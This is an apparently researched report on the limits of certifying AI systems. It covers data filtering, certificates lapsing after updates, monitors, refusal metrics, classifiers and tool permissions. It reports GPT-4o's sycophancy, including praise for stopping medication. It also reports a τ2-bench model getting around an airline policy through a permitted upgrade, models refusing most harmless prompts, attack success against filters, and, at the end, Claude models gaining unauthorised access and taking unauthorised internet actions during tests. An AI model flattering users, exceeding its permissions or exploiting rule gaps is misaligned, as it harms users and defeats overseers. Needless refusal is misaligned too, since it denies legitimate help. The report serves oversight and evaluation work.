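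Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on longer answers jumped sharply as the models got larger, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got the whole answer right more often than chance.

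Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice rule that gives 1 if the model's most likely option is correct and 0 otherwise. The multiple-choice rule creates a jump even when a task has only one step. If a model's probability for the right answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score goes from 0 to 1. With a rule that measures the squared difference between that probability and 1, the error falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer's team applied a rule of that kind to Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

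This explanation convincingly accounts for many published jumps in ability. Forecasters can also apply it by measuring partial progress and using enough test questions. But it doesn't make dangerous abilities predictable. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Scoring that gives no credit for partial success is sometimes appropriate. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a company's network is still outside. If an AI agent's success rate on the whole sequence rises from 0.1% to 60%, the company faces a sudden new danger, even if the agent improved smoothly at each step.

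Long tasks also magnify small forecasting errors. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get each step right between 98% and 99.5% of the time. On a task with 100 steps, the chance of success is then between 13% and 61%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, and that adds to the uncertainty. An agent that learns to check its work might catch half of its mistakes, which would raise its chance of success from 90% to 95% on each step and from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. A forecast based on the skill needed for each step would miss this improvement.

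The smooth curves used to forecast abilities come from comparing models within the same family. If a developer changes the training data or adds a new kind of reinforcement learning, the new model may not fit the curve. Forecasters also have to know which ability to measure. Nanda and colleagues found the right measure for a network they trained to add only after its training had finished.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people hunting for Easter eggs without knowing how many there are. It accepts that large models mostly improve gradually, but concludes that one model's abilities are not a safe guide to those of the next, larger model. Given Schaeffer and colleagues' reply, that conclusion seems too strong for familiar tasks with a good measure of partial progress, though it still seems right for tasks that nobody has thought to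 measure.

### Leaving hazardous material out

Developers have more control over what a model never learns. If they remove documents that teach a dangerous subject before training begins, a later user has to supply the knowledge instead of uncovering it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology related to biological weapons, and they measured this with questions about harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

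Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed this stage without further review. A small trained classifier could then select which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

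A multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because the model can guess. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

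The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA updates that scramble the model's internal activity on hazardous text while preserving its activity on other text. The two approaches performed about equally well on ordinary tests, but differed when the models received further training or information in the prompt.

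| What happens afterwards | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary text from Wikipedia | No gain in hazardous knowledge | Soon stops working |
| Further training on biothreat-related text | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Far less resistance |
| The answer is in the prompt | The model can use it | The model has trouble using it |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

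The first row matters most to a customer who adapts a model with no bad intentions. Circuit breaking failed even though the new text had nothing to do with biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, so further training can bring them back. Someone who tested the model just after the suppression would wrongly conclude that the hidden knowledge was gone.

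In the second row, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the methods applied after training. The further training used about 300 million tokens, far more than earlier studies had tried but only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be the greater obstacle, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A well-funded group with its own biologists would find this less of an obstacle.

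Even so, the result is close to the form a capability limit needs, because it specifies the knowledge, the test and the amount of further training through which the limit held. The researchers acknowledge that other attacks might do better. Their models were small and not very capable, and had never been fine-tuned into chatbots. Multiple-choice questions also do not show whether someone could carry out laboratory work. The experiment supports a claim about these models' knowledge, and extending it to a much larger model that can reason about biology from general principles would take new evidence.

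The third row shows a limit that no filter on training data can remove. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models could take the answer from it. An agent that searches the web could find such abstracts itself. They note that the model may then offer limited extra help, since a person could have searched too. That seems right for a single fact, but less so when an agent can combine hundreds of papers.

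Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, because circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use information in the prompt. No version held up when further training was combined with a prompt containing the answer. A company can restrict both training and prompts if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it can restrict neither if it publishes them.

The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with incorrect information and added them to the training data. They expected this to make the models even less knowledgeable, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

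Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific knowledge, but not from developing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can find and remove, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can arise without any particular document. If so, filtering could support a claim that a model lacks the knowledge to culture a certain virus, but would do little to prevent the side effects of training on insecure code.

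*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists open problems both in measures applied to training data and in measures applied to the model itself. Filtering training data is difficult in practice partly because developers have to choose which subjects are hazardous before the most expensive stage of training begins. If they discover that the finished model knows about another hazardous subject, they must either retrain it from the start or suppress that knowledge.

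## Why a certificate stops applying when the system is updated

A system can change after approval even if its model is never retrained. Besides its model, a chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), a harness, filters and often tools, and changing any of these can change what users get. To check whether a copy is still the certified one, engineers usually start with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

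| What changes | Example | Does the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Yes, unless the new training sits in a separate LoRA file |
| Numerical precision | The developer keeps 8 bits per weight instead of 16 to save memory | Only if the stored file changes, since software can also round the weights after loading them |
| System prompt | A new line asks for shorter answers | No |
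| Harness | The software deletes old messages sooner | No |
| Tools | An agent gains permission to send email | No |
| Retrieved data | Someone edits a manual that the model looks up | No |
| Filters | An engineer raises the score at which a filter blocks an answer | No |
| Serving software | A new release groups users' requests differently | No |

A developer can also hash the prompt, the harness code and the filters, and publish one hash for the whole list. That extends the check to everything the developer keeps in files. It still doesn't cover a website that an agent reads, or a tool that another company runs and can update at any time.

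A hash mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. Saving the same weights in a different file format produces a new hash, even though the model works exactly as before. A training run that removes the model's refusals also produces a new hash.

A match shows only which file an auditor received. Users never handle the file, so they can't check which file produces the answers they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies at four levels of assurance. At all but the lowest, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they examined and use it to confirm that the company has deployed the same one.

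### Identical weights, different answers

Such a signature has to be statistical because the same weights can produce different answers to the same prompt. One reason is random sampling. Answers may still vary when the developer turns sampling off and the model always picks the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

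Take a computer that keeps three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line each 4 disappears in rounding, while in the second the two 4s together are large enough to change the result. The chips that run language models usually round more finely, but they add thousands of numbers at a time and split the work into pieces. How they split it can depend on how many other users' requests they are handling. A token's score may therefore differ in its last digits between busy and quiet periods.

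A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because the highest-scoring token is well ahead of the rest. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change the pick, and the model then continues from a different text. If this happens once in 10,000 tokens on average, a 2,000-token answer has an 18% chance of diverging, and an agent that writes 100,000 tokens is almost certain to diverge.

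Engineers can write serving software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of load, though it runs somewhat slower. Another model of chip may still give slightly different results. A certificate could name the chip and the software version, but it would then lapse whenever the company bought new hardware.

This variation makes it harder to tell whether a system has changed. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts when an auditor certifies it, and 15 to a fresh set of 1,000 a month later. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about five, so the auditor has little evidence either way about whether anyone has altered the model.

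### The pace of release and the pace of evaluation

Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks language models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, including some increases within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would lengthen several of these periods.

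The index covers every company, so no single company replaced its best model that often. But companies also update models already in use, and the index may not show those updates. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks.

Outside evaluators often get less time than that. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, the longest well-documented period for a recent model in miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from public documents and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

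| Evaluation | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days |
| METR, an early version of GPT-4.5 | 7 days |
| METR, GPT-5 | 3 weeks of work |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | At least 20 business days for most serious risks |
| Limited-assurance audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | A few weeks to a few months, about $300,000–$600,000 |
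| Moderate-assurance audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Several months, about $1 million or more |

Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to the cost estimates. Having only a short time with a system can also leave an evaluator with nothing to report. According to miclchen, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

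An evaluation of twenty business days that started the day a typical leading model came out would finish four weeks later, with three weeks of the model's lead left. An audit lasting several months would finish after the model had lost its lead. Starting before release saves time, but the evaluator may then test a version that differs from the one the public gets.

A certificate can remain useful after a better model appears, because a hospital can keep using the older, certified model for as long as the developer keeps that version available and unchanged. The greater difficulty is a product that changes while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o did.

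### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is pleasing users by flattering them or endorsing whatever they feel or plan to do. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

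Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (before the update) | 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
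| 0.7 (either change alone) | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 (both changes) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

A developer who tested either change alone would see the honest answer win. With both, training starts to reward flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results, despite its testers' unease. A certificate based on the company's requirements at the time would have covered the update.

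Users soon posted examples. CNN (2025) reported one in which a user told ChatGPT that, in a version of the trolley problem, they had saved a toaster at the expense of some cows and cats. ChatGPT praised this as a clear choice that reflected what mattered to them. Another user said that ChatGPT told them it was proud of them after they reported stopping their medication. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on that case. These posts don't show how often ChatGPT gave such answers, but even a rare fault could have reached many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

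The update lasted only a few days:

- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the new version in stages.
- **27 April (Sunday):** The company concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- **28 April (Monday):** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Within a week, ChatGPT went from the old weights to the new weights, then to the new weights with a different system prompt, and then back to the old weights. A hash of the weights would have detected both changes of weights but not the new prompt, even though OpenAI thought the prompt removed much of the harm. The company could undo the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the earlier version.

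OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. It promised to explain future updates, test for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

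### Update opacity

People who rely on a system may not know that it has changed, or may notice the change but be unable to explain it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies cases where even expert users can't tell why a system gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input, a problem Hatherley had earlier named update opacity. This matters because people learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading.

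The paper's example is software that helps doctors decide whether a stroke patient should be treated on the spot, transferred to a specialist centre or kept under observation. Eight months after the software enters use, new firmware slightly changes the images from the hospitals' CT scanners. The provider retrains the model on recent scans. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system still meets every requirement in its original assessment. But it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer.

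Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it leaves a patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the update had changed the system's behaviour.

Telling users about every update would not solve this, since they would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which updates to disclose:

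1. Separate the changes that the original assessment allows from those that break its conditions. The latter require reassessment, a return to the earlier version or some other formal response.
2. Choose measures of whether the system works properly, such as accuracy or the effectiveness of human oversight, and divide their possible values into levels. In a simple case with accuracy alone, the boundaries might be 0.68 and 0.9. Dropping to a lower level also requires a formal response.
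3. If the system stays within its level, compare its current measurements with those from the day it entered service. Disclose the update if the distance between them exceeds a chosen threshold.

In symbols, with m(t₀) for the original measurements, m(t) for the current ones and ε for the threshold, the provider discloses when

Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

One simple choice for Δ is to add up the absolute changes. Take invented figures for the stroke software and a threshold of 0.05:

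| Measure | Original | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.10, so the provider must disclose the update. Without the last row the total would be only 0.02, and the provider would not have to tell the doctors. The rule therefore works only if someone chose to measure transfers by age before the problem arose. It would not have helped with GPT-4o unless sycophancy had been one of the measures. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures or thresholds, and want providers to document the reasons for their choices.

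The notice should depend on who receives it. Doctors would see a one-line banner in the software, giving the date of the update and warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Hospital managers would get a structured summary, and auditors a full log with test results. The provider would also record that the hospital had received and acknowledged the notice. This seems practical for a hospital with a few dozen trained staff. It is not yet known whether a banner would change how a rushed doctor uses the software, and the paper leaves that question to later studies.

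If updates are compared with the original measurements, then once a system has drifted past the threshold, every later update triggers a notice, even one that changes almost nothing. The provider could reset the baseline after each notice, but auditors would still need the original one to see how far the system had drifted since its approval.

### Rules for changing an approved system

Medical device regulators had to deal with changing software before language models became common. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer sets out what kinds of change to expect and how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. It must also monitor how the device performs in use. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can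 make those changes without a new application.

For the stroke software, a plan might allow the provider to retrain every three months on scans from the same hospitals, as long as each new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover extending the software to brain tumours. Such a plan suits a device with one purpose and an agreed measure of success. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot could write a similar plan for one use, but would struggle to list in advance all the behaviours that an update must not change.

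The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's safety or rights. A provider must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates aren't substantial modifications but still change how people ought to use the system, as in the stroke example.

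General-purpose models come under separate rules, and their developers don't need approval before release. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on a provider's duties for its modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is workable for assigning legal duties, but it is a poor guide to whether old test results still apply. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with computing power far below the threshold.

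Brundage and colleagues would make a certificate depend on the assumptions behind it. It would list the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the model to users, along with the changes that require a new evaluation. It could have an expiry date, or auditors could keep it "live" by tracking those assumptions and marking or downgrading it when one of them no longer holds. They don't propose one validity period for everything:

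- Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year.
- A new release, further training or a serious incident would prompt its own review.
- Automated monitoring would cover the model's behaviour and settings, which can change at any time.

| Rule or proposal | Allowed without fresh approval | Needs fresh approval or review |
|---|---|---|
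| FDA change control plan | Changes described in the plan and tested as it requires | Significant changes outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes foreseen in the assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Substantial modifications |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | All changes, since no prior approval exists | None, but a large modification brings legal duties |
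| Live certificates (Brundage and colleagues) | Changes that leave the certificate's assumptions intact | Material changes |

The word "material" in the last row is hard to apply to AI systems. Financial auditors have working thresholds for it, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system's abilities should trigger recertification.

Without such a threshold, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of difficult prompts when an auditor certifies it, and each of ten updates raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would need to run about 163,000 prompts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one of these increases with an ordinary statistical test. A developer that compares each version only with the one before will probably find no significant difference in any of the ten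 comparisons, even though the rate has doubled to 2% by the last one.

Comparing the latest version with the certified one makes the same problem much easier to detect, because about 2,300 prompts on each can distinguish 2% from 1% with the same reliability. A fixed limit, such as the 90% in the stroke example, also caps the drift, but only for the behaviour it measures. To repeat the comparison with new tests, the developer has to keep the certified version, its prompt, harness and serving software working for as long as the certificate lasts.

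## Why limits on outputs are hard to define and enforce

An output limit forbids an AI system from producing certain text or taking certain actions, whether or not the underlying model could produce them. A guarantee that the system obeys such a limit might survive updates better than a guarantee about the model. For example, if a bank could guarantee that its assistant never sends money abroad, it could replace the model every week and keep the guarantee. To certify an output limit, an examiner needs a definition that separates forbidden outputs from permitted ones and a mechanism that reliably stops the forbidden ones.

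### Refunds and dangerous help

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service and sets the rule "never issue a refund above 500 dollars". The refund tool can enforce it in one line:

```
if amount > 500: reject
```

The check needs only a number. It works the same way whether the customer is honest or the agent has misunderstood the complaint.

The rule "never give dangerous help" can't be checked from the text of an answer alone, because whether the answer is dangerous depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will combine it with. The same explanation of how a virus enters a cell could help a student with homework, be familiar to a virologist, or be the last step someone needs to cause harm.

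Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a real request of this kind, which Anthropic's systems blocked. A user wanted help writing a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic was suspicious partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. The same research proposed by a vaccine laboratory might have looked acceptable.

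Harm can also build up over several harmless-looking messages. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds reasonable, but together they show that the user is preparing a romance scam. A rule applied to each answer separately would miss the scam.

Dangerous cases are hard to list in advance. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the other software around them. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

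A system can obey a precise rule and still defeat its purpose. An agent that pays two 300-dollar refunds on one order never breaks the shop's 500-dollar limit on a single refund. The shop can fix the rule by capping the total refund per order, but only after someone has noticed the gap. Something similar happened in τ2-bench, a test in which a model acts as an airline's service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the test's designers expected models to refuse them. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, the model first upgraded the customer's cabin, which the policy permitted, and then changed the flights. In this case the customer benefited and nobody was harmed.

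### Why a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety

Developers often measure output limits by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic wants such a test to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate measures only whether the model declined, so a program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would score 100%.

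Refusing can itself be harmful. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a refusal test but give a person in crisis no support and no route to human help. In biology and computer security, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but leave out operational details that would enable an attack. It recommends measuring both help with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

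*RefusalBench*, which tests models on prompts about biological research, suggests that Anthropic is right to object to measures that reward refusing. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, since it sells a general-purpose assistant. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. On harmless prompts, the same nine models' refusal rates ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A regulator who looked only at the dangerous prompts would have rated these two models about equally safe.

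*RefusalBench* combines the two rates into one score, called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

The one-line program scores 1 − 1 = 0, Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.92, and Kimi K2.6 scores at most 0.09. This score is a much better summary than a refusal rate, but it gives both kinds of error the same weight. For a question about nerve agents, one harmful answer may matter more than thousands of unnecessary refusals, so a certifier would want to see the two rates separately.

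A plain refusal rate remains useful where refusal is always the right answer, as with requests for child abuse material. Even there, testing single prompts isn't enough, because people often approach a forbidden request gradually. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which a second model plays the user and reacts to each answer. According to Business Standard, the tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate. This is much stricter than scoring single replies, because a small chance of failure in each reply adds up over a long conversation.

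Developers increasingly use another model to grade all those conversations. Anthropic warns that such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses, or mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning. It recommends checking them against human experts. That helps, but the experts also need to agree on what counts as dangerous help, and that definition is still missing.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

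Some rules are clear but can't be enforced by a program that watches a system and stops it in time. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules these are. It considers monitors that observe each step a program takes and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. A monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

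It follows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

- The rule judges each sequence of steps by itself, without comparing it with other possible sequences.
- Once a sequence has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. In symbols, with σ for a sequence of steps and σ[..i] for its first i steps:

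if σ breaks the rule, then for some i, σ[..i] followed by anything at all also breaks it

The damage is done at a definite point, and a monitor can try to act just before it. Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in "nothing read" and allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and blocks every later attempt to send.

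The table applies the test to five rules that the shop might want for its agent.

| Rule | When a violation shows | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never issue a refund above 500 dollars | When the agent requests the refund | Yes |
| Never send a message after reading a customer's file | At the first message after the reading | Yes, by remembering one fact |
| Answer every customer eventually | Never, because the answer could still come | No |
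| Never let a customer's nationality affect a refund | Only in a comparison with what the agent would have done for someone else | No |
| Never give dangerous help | Perhaps months later, when someone uses the answer | Not as it stands |

A deadline improves the third rule. "Answer every customer within 24 hours" has a definite moment of violation, and Schneider fixes rules about access to a shared computer in the same way. But a monitor cannot prevent the deadline from arriving, and halting the agent would not produce an answer. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. AI developers use both kinds of oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring, which reviews a model's work afterwards, separately from measures that block actions. Such a review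 may limit the damage, but it does not enforce the rule.

The rule that nationality must not affect refunds restricts the flow of information. An observer can't tell from one refund decision whether nationality affected it. Schneider notes that monitors said to control information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that implies it. For instance, the shop could hide every customer's nationality from the agent. This would enforce the rule, but the agent then couldn't answer questions about import duties that depend on where customers live and what passports they hold.

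A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any weaker version of it, but it may block things that the weaker version allows. At the extreme, a monitor can enforce every safety property by forbidding everything, as when a chatbot refuses all questions.

The rule "never give dangerous help" has the form of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A monitor can't enforce it directly, because the harm happens outside the conversation, where the monitor can't detect it. Developers therefore replace it with a rule about the text, such as "never show an answer that the filter scores above 0.9", which a monitor can enforce perfectly. An examiner could trace this new rule to a requirement, test it and certify it, and still not know how much dangerous help gets through, because that depends on how well the score matches the danger.

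### Trained refusals

Developers enforce output limits with refusals trained into the model, filters around it, and permissions on its tools and networks.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes training the model to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to cause harm. One advantage of refusals over the other layers is that they can be partial. A model can explain how a company should protect itself against a cyberattack without giving instructions for carrying one out.

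Trained refusals require more assumptions about the model than the other two layers do. A refusal comes from the same weights as everything else the model does, so there is no separate part for an examiner to test or replace. Anyone who relies on refusals has to assume the model will treat untested prompts as it treated the tested ones. When a refusal fails, the model answers the prompt and nothing flags the failure. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the new data is harmless. A trained refusal isn't a monitor in Schneider's sense, because nothing outside the model is checking it.

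### Filters and rare requests

A filter scores the request, the answer or both, and the system withholds the answer if the score passes a threshold. The filter doesn't depend on how the main model produced the text, so the examiner needs to understand less about that model. But the filter is usually a trained model too, and its score is reliable only if harmful text can be recognised from the text alone.

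Filters also have to find harmful requests, which are very rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | about 10 million |

The filter misses only one harmful request, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, as with the probe for deception. If the service blocks everything the filter flags, it turns away 10,000 people with ordinary questions. Having staff review the flagged requests instead, at two minutes each, would take about 340 hours.

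The false alarms won't fall evenly across users. Questions about viruses resemble questions about weapons more than questions about cooking do. If 100,000 of the requests are about biology and all the false alarms are among them, the filter blocks one biology question in ten, though its overall error rate is still 0.1%. A hospital or university that wanted to use the system couldn't learn this from a certificate that gave only the overall rate.

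Published figures for real filters are in the same range. Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its successor.

| Filter | Share of ordinary requests blocked | Blocked per 10 million | Evidence on harmful requests |
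|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% get through |
| First constitutional classifiers | 0.38% more than without them | 38,000 | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded, against 86% without the filter |
| Successor | 0.05% | 5,000 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts by testers |

The large improvement in the third column matters a great deal to users. The successor achieves it partly by using one filter that uses little compute to screen everything, and another that uses more compute to examine only the exchanges that look suspicious. In the example above, suppose a second filter kept 99% of the harmful requests that the first had flagged and cleared 95% of the harmless ones. The service would then block 98 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so about one in six blocked requests would be harmful.

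The last column is harder to use in a certificate because its entries don't measure the same thing. The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of artificial attacks, and the 198,000 attempts came from people who were choosing what to try next. Neither is a random sample of what future attackers will send, so neither gives a miss rate for real use. A miss rate for single requests is also a poor measure of how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 70 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The attacker would also set off dozens of alarms first, so a developer who counts alarms per account is much more likely to stop that person than the filter alone.

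Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter can catch every harmful prompt if it uses much less computation than the model.

A filter on a model's outputs does not change its capabilities. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards than Claude Fable 5.2, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A certificate for Fable's output limits would therefore not apply to Mythos, even though their weights could have the same hash.

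### Permissions on tools and networks

Permissions limit what a system can do, whatever text the model writes. An agent without an email tool can write a threatening letter but can't email it. Of the three layers, permissions are the closest to ordinary engineering, and computer scientists have known since the 1970s what they require. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* gives the conditions for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks permissions. The monitor must get control at every event relevant to the rule, block any event that would break the rule, and be impossible to tamper with.

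For the shop, the first condition means that the agent has no other way to pay a customer, such as issuing store credit through a different tool. The check must also run before the payment goes out, and the agent must not be able to edit the check's code. An engineer can confirm all of this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

Permissions fail when someone sets them up wrongly, or when the system does something harmful that they allow. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised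 actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model misused it.

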